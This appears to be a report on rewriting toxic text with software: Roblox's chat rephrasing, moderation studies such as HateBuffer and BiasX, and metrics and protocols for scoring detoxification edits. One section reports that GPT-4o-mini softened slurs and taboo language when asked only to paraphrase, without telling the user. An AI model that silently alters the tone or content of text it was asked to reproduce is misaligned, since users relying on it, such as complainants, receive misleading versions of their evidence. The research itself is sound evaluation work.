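| Notice of a change | That something was wrong, but not how bad it was | That their wording broke a rule, if the notice reaches them | How often the software edits, but not how well |
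| Original on request | Exactly what changed, if they choose to look | How the software altered their words, if they can look too | Whether a particular edit was fair |
| Explanation | What kind of harm the text contained | What to avoid next time | The software's reason, which may be wrong |
| Original stored for reviewers | Nothing | Nothing at first, but an appeal can draw on the real words | The full record, including patterns across many texts |

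Storing the original does little for readers and authors unless they are told about the edit, because people who don't know about it won't ask for a review. An explanation, such as the one DetoxLLM attaches to each rewrite, is most useful next to the original, where someone can check it. Wang, who built AMEND, warns that automatic rewriting can become "covert censorship" and recommends keeping an auditable record of the system's decisions.

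Showing the original on request would be a mistake for example C, the courteous answer with dangerous instructions, because the user could get the instructions with one click. The corrected answer could instead include a note that it omits a step that might get someone hurt, while the developer keeps the original where only reviewers can open it.

### Roblox's chat rephrasing

Roblox, an online game platform with many young players, announced on 5 March 2026 that it would rewrite swearing in players' chat, according to TechNave's *Roblox introduces an AI chat filter that rewrites swears in real time* (2026). Its filter used to replace forbidden text with hash marks, so a player who swore while warning a friend about a monster might send only hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might now become "Hurry up!" GamesBeat's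 *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity* reports that the software can delete the offending word or swap it for a milder one.

Roblox shows everyone in the chat a notice that the message has been rephrased, and the sender also sees what is not allowed. The original message still counts as a violation, so a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before. At launch, the feature covered only profanity, and only in chats between players of similar ages whose ages Roblox had checked, or with contacts they had marked as trusted.

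This combination makes sense for swearing. Teammates get the useful part of the message and know that it has changed, and the rewrite doesn't exempt the sender from the rules. The announcement doesn't mention a way for other players to open the original, so they probably can't tell how rude it was. That hardly matters for "Hurry up!", but it would matter if Roblox extended the feature to insults or threats, because the target would see only the milder version.

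Roblox has published no figures on how often the rewrites keep the meaning. The 5% drop in filtered messages and 6% drop in penalties from abuse reports that it cites come from an earlier experiment with warnings and time-outs. There seems to have been no independent evaluation of the feature or change to it since. The company admits that some rewrites will be imperfect, and it eventually wants to stop using hash marks entirely. It might do better to keep them for messages it can't rewrite reliably, since hash marks don't misrepresent what the sender said.

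### The HateBuffer experiment

The best evidence on whether people can recognise harm in softened text comes from a study of content moderation. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool meant to protect people who have to read hate speech all day. They asked 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderation experience, to moderate comments for a fictional news site. Each participant read 100 real news comments, half of them hateful, rated how hateful each one was, and chose whether to keep or delete it.

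The participants worked in four groups of 20:

- The control group saw the original comments, with the target highlighted and the offensive words underlined.
- The second group saw a grey box over the target.
- The third group saw the target but read milder versions of the offensive words. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", for example, that word became "embarrassing moment".
- The fourth group saw comments with both changes and could click to reveal the original target or words.

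GPT-4o wrote the milder versions, and for each comment the researchers picked the three that best kept its meaning. They marked and reworded the harmless comments in a similar way, so that participants couldn't spot hate speech from the marks alone.

The table gives the average results. Recall is the share of the hateful comments that participants deleted. Mood scores run from −24 to 24, and higher scores mean better moods. Higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

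| | Control | Target hidden | Words softened | Both, with originals on a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Mood, before and after | 12.0, 2.0 | 10.7, 2.7 | 10.4, 0.2 | 10.4, −0.3 |
| Fatigue, before and after | 2.6, 9.1 | 2.3, 6.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 3.8, 10.5 |

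All three edited versions lowered the severity ratings. After adjusting for each person's general strictness, Park and colleagues found a significant difference between the groups (F = 6.53, p = .001). The edited-version groups each differed from the control group (p = .006, .001 and .002, in the order of the table), but not from one another.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .377) or recall (p = .173). They did differ in time (H = 15.38, p = .002), with the two groups that read softened words taking at least seven minutes longer than the others.

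The tool did not protect participants' mood or energy as hoped. Mood fell and fatigue rose significantly in every group, and afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in mood (F = 0.84, p = .477) or fatigue (F = 0.90, p = .447). Yet 75% of participants who read softened words agreed that the softening had protected their well-being. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra reading time and the effort of guessing the original words may have cancelled out the benefit. They also note that the session was short compared with a moderator's working day.

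### What the moderators could still see

Softening appeared to make hate speech look less severe without causing moderators to miss more of it. Interviews help explain why. People who read "a person with foggy mind" could easily guess what kind of insult it had replaced, and many who read softened words judged the whole comment instead of looking for rude words. If readers can still work out the insult, the edit has made the comment seem less severe but has not hidden the harm.

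But the higher recall doesn't show that people became better at recognising hate. Half the comments were hateful, so accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments deleted and the share of harmless comments kept. This means the control group wrongly deleted about 4% of the harmless comments, the group with softened words 7%, and the group that could reveal the originals 13%. That last group deleted about 9 percentage points more of both the hateful and the harmless comments than the control group did, probably because its members had become more willing to delete. One participant who read softened words said that she often imagined the worst case.

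With only 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real loss. Based on the published averages and spreads, a rough 95% interval for the effect of softening on recall runs from 12 points worse to 22 points better.

The participants also had advantages that ordinary readers lack. The researchers had explained the edits to them, marked the edited words, and asked them to look for hate. The experiment therefore tested softening with a notice and provides little evidence about silent replacement. Someone who casually reads a softened comment without knowing about the edit has no reason to suspect that the original was harsher.

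Hiding the target seems riskier than softening the words. The group that couldn't see targets had the lowest recall, although the difference could be chance. Half of that group disagreed that hiding targets helped with the task. One participant pointed out that calling someone incompetent can be fair comment or prejudice, depending on who the target is. In interviews, people from both groups without a reveal option wanted to delete some comments they had kept. In those comments, the software had often hidden or neutralised a contemptuous name for a group, which removed the clearest sign of hate.

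The option to see the original addressed this problem, and 85% of the people who had it said it helped them moderate. Five of the ten people interviewed from that group opened originals often because they felt responsible for getting the decision right, while one avoided them and revealed the original words only twice. Casual readers can choose whether to see the original, but a moderator who has to decide on a penalty should see it.

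### Softening that nobody requested

The software in these systems edits text because developers programmed it to. Language models can also soften text without being instructed to, and then there may be no notice or record of the change. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the instruction "Paraphrase the following sentence", without mentioning tone. They used 23,347 English sentences from the web, each containing one of 599 expressions, many of them slurs or other offensive terms. They submitted each sentence three times, and the model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

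Ten native speakers with experience in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal or polite, informal, derogatory, or taboo, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. This produced labels for 2,269 sentences.

| Original | Stayed in the same category | Average shift in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
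| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

The levels run from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo), so a typical taboo sentence dropped almost two levels. More than half of the taboo sentences became informal. In one example, a greeting with a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual".

Some of this movement could come from annotator disagreement, because a sentence already in the top category can only move down. Ferrara and colleagues therefore used Bowker's test, which checks whether sentences move between categories equally often in each direction. The movement was unequal (χ² = 138.3, p < 0.0001), so the softening looks real. But the study covers one model from July 2024, which may not represent current models. It also didn't test whether telling the model to keep the tone would have prevented the softening.

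The effect matters whenever the original tone is part of the information. An employee who asks an assistant to paraphrase a colleague's abusive messages for a formal complaint could weaken their case, and neither the employee nor the manager might notice. Software would not reliably catch the change either. Of the 12 classifiers that Ferrara and colleagues tested on the same categories, the best had an F1 score of only 0.53, and several language models gave the originals and the paraphrases much the same labels. The simplest protection is to attach the original messages to the complaint.

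### Spelling out the insult

A model can also state the harm that a text only implies, which is the opposite of softening it. The milder version of the landlord post reads, "Tenants from Northfield may not be the best fit for this street." A model softening this post would find little to change, but a model explaining it could say that it implies people from Northfield make bad tenants.

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, tested explanations of this kind with 454 crowdworkers who acted as moderators. Everyone judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten with subtle prejudice, and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers saw only the post, while others also saw the name of the group it concerned, an explanation written by GPT-3.5, or one written by the researchers.

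The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. Explanations can therefore also prevent needless deletions, for example when a post swears about the weather without attacking anybody. The model's explanations added only 2.4 points on the subtly prejudiced posts. Naming the group alone didn't help, and 56% of the workers who saw only the name found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a full explanation.

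The model's explanations helped less partly because four of its ten explanations for the subtly prejudiced posts were wrong. One described a prejudiced post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the workers who read it judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, even when readers can see the original post. If the software had also softened the post, the workers would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

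Explanations also raised the median decision time from 10.6 seconds to about 15, which Zhang and colleagues consider partly justified because they wanted people to think harder.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the words naming the target and type of attack. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the policy rule saved no time. Neither changed accuracy significantly, probably because these moderators already knew the policy well.

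The tags came from human annotations, with some deliberate errors added. The best model for producing them had an F1 score of about 53%, so the tags in a working system would have contained many more mistakes. Tagging also depends on having particular words to mark, so it is more useful for "immigrants are parasites" than for the post about tenants.

Sometimes the missing information is cultural. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o search the web and write background notes on Korean comments for moderators from other countries. Without such notes, two students had marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, not knowing that Koreans widely condemn the people who collaborated with colonial rule. The accuracy of three non-Korean participants rose from 22% to 61% with the notes, but they judged the same 12 comments both times, so seeing the comments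 again may also have helped.

A moderation screen could combine softening and explaining by showing "This comment blames women for the country's problems" next to the softened text, with the original one click away. The moderator would know what the comment claimed and whom it attacked before choosing whether to read the abuse. The explanation would have to be accurate, though, and neither HateBuffer nor BiasX tested this combination.

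### Whether to spare the reader

The case for hiding harmful words is that readers shouldn't have to suffer abuse to take part in a conversation. One HateBuffer participant said comments about a gender would hurt more if it was her own. A member of the control group started to wonder whether some baseball players had really done something wrong, just from reading comments about them. These are individual impressions, and the mood scores showed no benefit. Still, ordinary readers have a better claim to protection than moderators because they don't have to judge the abuse.

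An edit can spare readers without deceiving them, however. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes only what its user asks it to and marks everything it alters. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder might filter pictures of food that would be harmless to most people. The reader chooses what to hide, and the post stays unchanged for everyone else, so this approach avoids most of the objections to silent editing.

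One objection to hiding abusive messages is that it destroys evidence. A person who receives 50 of them may need the exact words to convince a school, an employer or the police, and politely reworded versions would not convince them. The platform can address this by storing the originals, provided the recipient knows they exist and can get them released. Storing them is risky if they contain private information such as somebody's home address, so the platform should limit who can open them and how long it keeps them.

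Another objection is that edits can falsely reassure readers. If a threat reaches its target as a mild complaint, the target may not take precautions. The HateBuffer moderators still deleted hateful comments that they rated as less severe, but they knew about the edits. Edits may also help hateful comments past later filters. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they perform poorly when a text only implies the hate or paraphrases the names of groups, as an edit does when it changes a group's name to "those people". A notice reduces the risk for readers, but if a message contains a threat, the platform should withhold it, tell the target why, and keep the original.

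The last objection is that an edit attributes to people words they didn't write. Park and colleagues reply that softening changes a comment's style but keeps its content, so a judgement about the softened version could reasonably apply to the original too. This holds only if the rewrite is faithful, and the many corrections to Wang and colleagues' Chinese drafts show that this is far from guaranteed. Park and colleagues also overlook that people are responsible for their style. Softening can make an abusive writer look reasonable or, if done clumsily, make a merely rude writer look prejudiced.

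Letting authors approve a rewrite before it appears would solve this for forum posts, but a fast game chat leaves no time for approval, so the notice there should make clear that software chose the words. Park and colleagues point out that an author who appeals a decision will argue about the original, while the moderator may have read only the edited version. Whoever hears the appeal should have both versions.

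## Measuring whether an edit worked

Whether Park's guided edits outperformed the alternatives depended on how much weight the score gave to toxicity, and LLaDA-Guard's conversion rate did not measure whether edits preserved meaning. Readers of such results need to know what each score measures and which bad edits could still score well.

### The usual scores

According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers still mostly score detoxified text on how harmless it is, how well it keeps the original meaning, and how fluent it is. They sometimes multiply the three scores to rank systems.

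The harmlessness score is usually a toxicity classifier's probability that the edited text is non-toxic. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would find the text acceptable. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API's scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the level of agreement among annotators.

For meaning, many researchers use embedding similarity. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, u or v, and the software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

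cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

BERTScore instead matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. Both measures can miss a small word that changes the meaning. "The driver was late" and "The driver was not late" share almost all their tokens, so they will probably get a high score. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) compared more than a dozen similarity measures with human ratings of 14,000 sentence pairs and found none comparable to human judgement.

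Studies differ most in how they score fluency. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) notes that perplexity has no upper limit and that an unnatural sentence made of common words can score well on it. The paper instead uses a classifier trained to recognise grammatical sentences. Some detoxification competitions used chrF, which counts the character sequences an edit shares with a human rewrite, so a fluent edit in different words scores badly.

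### Why the joint score needs one product per text

The joint score, J, multiplies the three scores for each text and then averages the products over all n texts:

J = (1/n) × sum of (harmlessness × meaning × fluency)

The order matters. Suppose an editor produces one harmless rewrite that has lost the meaning and one faithful rewrite that is still toxic:

| | Harmlessness | Meaning | Fluency | Product |
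|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Neither rewrite is usable, so J is correctly 0. Multiplying the averages would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which would wrongly imply that the editor had some success.

Krishna and colleagues showed that averaging each score across all sentences before combining the scores can rank a useless system first. They built a program for making informal sentences formal that copied 40% of its inputs and replaced the rest with random formal sentences. When they combined the averages with a geometric mean, this program scored 58.9 out of 100, just ahead of two serious systems with 58.7 and 58.5. When they instead multiplied the scores for each sentence and then averaged the products, it scored 7.3, while the other two scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed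 had combined the scores sentence by sentence.

Even when J is calculated correctly, it doesn't show how an edit failed. An edit that scores 0.5 for harmlessness and 1 for meaning gets the same product as one with those scores reversed. Treating the two as equal might be acceptable for a rude complaint, but for an assistant's answer with dangerous instructions, the first edit could be far worse.

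### How a bad edit can score well

A more serious fault is that a meaning score based on similarity to the original can reward an edit for keeping the harm. Of the two rewrites of the post against tenants from Northfield, the polite one, "Tenants from Northfield may not be the best fit for this street", might score 0.95 for harmlessness, 0.85 for meaning and 1 for fluency, for a product of 0.81. The other, "Landlords in this street should check references", might score 0.99, 0.50 and 1, for a product of only 0.50, because removing the prejudice made it less similar to the original.

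Comparing the edit with a human rewrite, as well as with the original, helps if the rewrite is good. But some texts have no harmless version, so there is no proper rewrite to compare with, and similarity to the original is most misleading for these texts.

Scores also become unreliable when researchers tune an editor against the classifier that later grades it, because the classifier will repeat its mistakes in the evaluation, as PolicyMem's detector could. A different classifier doesn't help much if it was trained on the same labels. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers trained models on Perspective API's scores, then evaluated them with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on data that Perspective's maker supplied for three competitions, so it is not fully independent of Perspective. *LLM in the Loop* went further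 and used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the rewrites and check their meaning.

Toxicity scores miss polite harm, such as the dangerous instructions in example C, and can be unreliable for some kinds of rudeness too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score for political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. A guard model is better for scoring example C, provided the editor wasn't tuned on that model.

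### Automatic scores and human ratings in nine languages

The best test of these measures is to compare them with people's ratings. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* did this for Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Its 16,600 pairs of original and edited sentences came from 100 toxic sentences in each language and the output of 20 detoxification systems. Native speakers rated whether each edit was fluent, whether it meant the same as the original, and which of the two was more toxic.

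The study compared simple text overlap, embedding similarity, toxicity classifiers, measures from machine translation and language models acting as judges. The main translation measure, xCOMET, is a neural network that reads the original, the edit and a human rewrite together. Two other proposed measures also use the human rewrite:

- The new meaning score is 0.4 × similarity to the original + 0.6 × similarity to the human rewrite.
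- The new toxicity score depends on how the edit compares with both texts. It is 0 if the edit seems more toxic than the original, and 1 if it seems at least as harmless as the human rewrite.

The table summarises how well each measure's ranking of the edits matched the human ratings (Spearman's rank correlation).

| Quality | Older measure | Newer measure | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
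| Fluency | chrF: near zero in five languages | xCOMET: weak in German and Hindi, moderate in Amharic and Russian | Llama 3.3 70B best in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian |
| Meaning | Similarity to the original: best automatic measure in five languages | Similarity to both texts: better than the judges in six languages | Mostly behind the newer similarity measure |
| Toxicity | Classifier's probability: better than the newer score only in English | Comparison with both texts: better than every judge only in Chinese | GPT-4.1-mini strong in all nine |
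| Joint score | Lowest in all nine | Combination of the three newer measures best in five; xCOMET and toxicity alone best in four | Not compared |

The old joint score is clearly the worst choice, yet many published rankings used it. The fluency results contradict *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, which describes xCOMET's correlation with human fluency judgements as "near-perfect".

Similarity to the original matched the human ratings of meaning surprisingly well, but this result doesn't justify using the measure on texts that are harmful because of what they claim. The raters had to say whether two texts meant the same thing, and a person who counts an insult as part of the meaning will mark down an edit that removes it. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* warns that this tendency favours edits that stay close to the source. The sentences also came from a competition about explicit toxicity,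 where a good edit often changes only a few words.

Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned as a judge on human ratings of 14 systems and tested on the other six. Its toxicity scores had the best correlation with human ratings in five languages. However, all the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so the judge had already seen the originals in training and may do less well on new ones.

No measure performed best on every dataset. On a separate Russian dataset of 875 toxic sentences, the new toxicity score beat both language models it was compared with, but nearly all the judges had beaten it on the Russian sentences in the nine-language data. Developers should therefore test a judge on the kind of text the editor will handle.

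### GemDetox under a different judge

GemDetox won the automatic ranking of the TextDetox 2025 competition in both groups of languages. The organisers then rescored the entries with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on human comparisons from the previous year. This model replaced the toxicity classifier and the similarity score, and xCOMET still measured fluency.

| Joint score | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, model judge | Six languages, automatic | Six languages, model judge |
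|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |

GemDetox fell from first to third in both groups, but only one system overtook it in each, because the new ranking counted the human rewrites as an entry and placed them first. That system was MetaDetox in the nine languages with training pairs. In the other six, a team called ReText.Ai beat GemDetox by 0.722 to 0.720. Over all 15 languages, GemDetox still had the best average of the three, with 0.767 against 0.764 for MetaDetox and 0.754 for ReText.Ai.

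Some loss was to be expected, because GemDetox had used the automatic joint score to choose among its three versions of each sentence, and that selection would help less once the score changed.

The larger change is in the distance between people and machines. Human rewrites led GemDetox by 0.169 in the first group under the automatic score, and by 0.022 under the model judge. The automatic harmlessness formula may explain part of this. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* prints it as

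harmlessness = ½ × (p + share of human rewrites with a probability of at least p)

where p is the classifier's probability that the edit is non-toxic. An unedited insult with a p of 0.05 would score ½ × (0.05 + 1) = 0.525, because the human rewrite has a higher probability. A good edit with a p of 0.99 would score only 0.495 if the human rewrite had 0.97. The inequality may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a penalty for edits that are more toxic than the human ones. But if the organisers' software calculated the formula as printed, that would explain why copying the input earned almost half a point in this competition.

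In French, the model judge scored GemDetox at 0.889 and the human rewrites at 0.724. GemDetox may have written better edits than the linguist, or the judge may be biased toward text written by a model. Only people's ratings of the same edits could show whether the new judge is better than the old one.

### How model judges treat "you"

A judge can also flag text because of a harmless word that editors often remove. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, October 2026) compared language models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

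When Yue changed only the pronouns in toxic comments that addressed someone, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. An editor that turned "You are a fool" into "They are a fool" could therefore appear to remove some of the toxicity when it had only changed the insult's target.

Other models have the same problem as Haiku. Yue tested seven models, each set to flag as many comments as the crowd did. Every model was between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment that used words like "you" at least four times as one that never used them. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not solve the problem.

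Overall agreement with people did not reveal the bias either. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points in the crowd's. When the models flagged at the same rate as the crowd, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted this trend most. A judge that usually agrees with people could likewise favour one of two editors because that editor removes "you" more often.

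The bias may matter less for assistants, because in conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word did not make Haiku more likely to flag a safe turn. Yue's comments were mostly unedited, so the study doesn't show how much the bias has changed any published ranking of editors.

When shown the comment that a toxic reply was answering, both models also missed more toxic replies if that comment was itself toxic. Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones, while Qwen2.5 7B flagged 27% and 17%. A harsh original may similarly make the harm left in an edit look mild, so a judge should assess the edit on its own before comparing it with the original.

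### Dialects and identity terms

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that toxicity labels can also penalise the way a group speaks. The study applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model. These methods changed what the model generated and did not edit finished comments.

The researchers measured how well the model predicted harmless tweets. One detoxification method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times that on White-aligned English before treatment to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African-American English prompts and were especially likely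 to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues traced this to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxicity, so classifiers learn to associate it with harm, as they do with the names of minority groups. GPT-2 is long out of date, but a classifier trained on such labels would cause the same problem when grading edits. It could give a friendly message a better score after an editor turned it into standard English, even though the original was harmless.

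Scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An editor that left the Hindi word in place would look successful by this measure.

### What happens when Perspective API closes

Perspective API is still running in October 2026, but it will close at the end of the year. Under its closure notice, new requests for access ended in February 2026, so a researcher without access can no longer use it to check an earlier result.

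Even people with access cannot reliably repeat old measurements, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

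Perspective's closure makes the problem permanent. For instance, Hallinan and colleagues reported average Perspective scores for MaRCo's edits, but from January nobody will be able to recalculate those scores or measure a new editor the same way. Their human comparison is easier to repeat because new raters can judge the same pairs of edits.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a replacement classifier on the same texts to see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive can't replace the service, though, because it has no scores for new edits.

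The replacements for Perspective also have drawbacks. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Open guard models such as Llama Guard let users define harm in a prompt, so two studies using the same model can measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a recorded version. For detoxification, the most useful precaution is to publish the edited texts so others can apply a better measure later.

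### A protocol with separate rates

The alternative to a single score is to count each type of failure. El-Haj already did part of this for Arabic by having three native speakers judge whether an edit removed the offence, kept the meaning or added new content. A fuller protocol could work as follows:

1. **Choose the texts before running the editor.** Include harmless texts and texts with no harmless version. Report every refusal and every withheld text, so that an editor can't improve its results by avoiding difficult cases.
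2. **Have raters mark the original.** They note what is harmful and what should survive, before they see the edit. For an assistant's answer they also need the user's question.
3. **Show the edit alone to other raters.** They see exactly what a user would see, including any notice, and say whether it seems harmful and whether they can tell that something harmful was there.
4. **Compare the two versions.** The raters who marked the original decide whether any harm remains and whether the edit changed harmless content without need. They can rate fluency separately.
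5. **Use an independent automatic judge, if any.** It must have played no part in training the editor, choosing between versions or deciding when to stop. Its version and prompt should be public, and researchers should report its agreement with the raters for each kind of text.

The results are three rates:

- residual harm = edits that leave harm / harmful originals
- over-modification = edits that needlessly change harmless content / all edits
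- concealment = edits that leave harm without its visible signs, or don't tell the reader that harm was there / harmful originals

Raters will sometimes disagree, for instance about whether the edit should keep the attack on the budget's supporters in example B. Researchers should publish these disagreements, because a majority vote would hide them. The protocol also costs more than running a classifier and exposes raters to abusive text, so a developer might use the automatic judge for daily tests and human raters to decide whether to release the editor.

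### Ten invented edits

Here is the protocol applied to ten short texts. "Signs gone" means the edit removed the visible signs of harm but left the harm itself, and "not told" means the reader doesn't learn that harm was there.

| | Original | Edit | Notice | Harm left | Needless change | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is my damn parcel, you clowns? | Where is my parcel? | Yes | No | No | No |
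| 2 | Where is my damn parcel, you clowns? | Thank you for your efforts with my parcel. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Only an idiot would vote for this budget. | Only someone who can't count would vote for this budget. | No | Yes | No | Signs gone, not told |
| 4 | No landlord should accept tenants from Northfield. | Tenants from Northfield may not be the best fit. | Yes | Yes | No | Signs gone |
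| 5 | The bus was late. That's what you get with drivers from Northfield. | The bus was late. | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | You blind fool, that was never a penalty. | You blind idiot, that was never a penalty. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | My Muslim neighbour fixed the fence. | My neighbour fixed the fence. | No | None to begin with | Yes | No |
| 8 | Refund me or I'll smash your windows. | Refund me or I may have to pay you a visit. | No | Yes | No | Signs gone, not told |
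| 9 | The fumes are dangerous, but mix these two cleaners. | Mix these two cleaners for a sparkling bath. | No | Yes | Yes | Signs gone, not told |
| 10 | You lazy lot lost my form twice. | You lost my form twice. | No | No | No | Not told |

Nine of the originals are harmful, and five of their edits still contain harm, so the rate of residual harm is 5/9, or 56%. Three of the ten edits change something harmless unnecessarily, so the over-modification rate is 30%. The concealment rate is also 5/9, but the set of edits is different. For example, edit 6 leaves an insult visible, while edit 10 removes the harm but hides that it was there. Only edits 1 and 5 avoid every failure.

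A classifier that detected only rude words would reject edit 6 and accept the other nine. The measured success rate would be 90%, although half of the edited texts are still harmful. The accepted edits would include edit 9, which is probably the most dangerous because it deletes the warning about the fumes.

Developers can use the separate rates to decide what to fix. Adding a notice to every edit would fix edit 10 and lower the concealment rate to 4/9, but it would not change the rate of residual harm. Edits 2 and 7 need a more cautious editor, and the outputs behind edits 4 and 8 should probably never have been sent to an editor.

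Ten texts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to judge a system. With five failures among nine harmful texts, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of residual harm runs from about 27% to 81%. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 400 harmful texts, and about another 400 for each language or kind of text they report separately.
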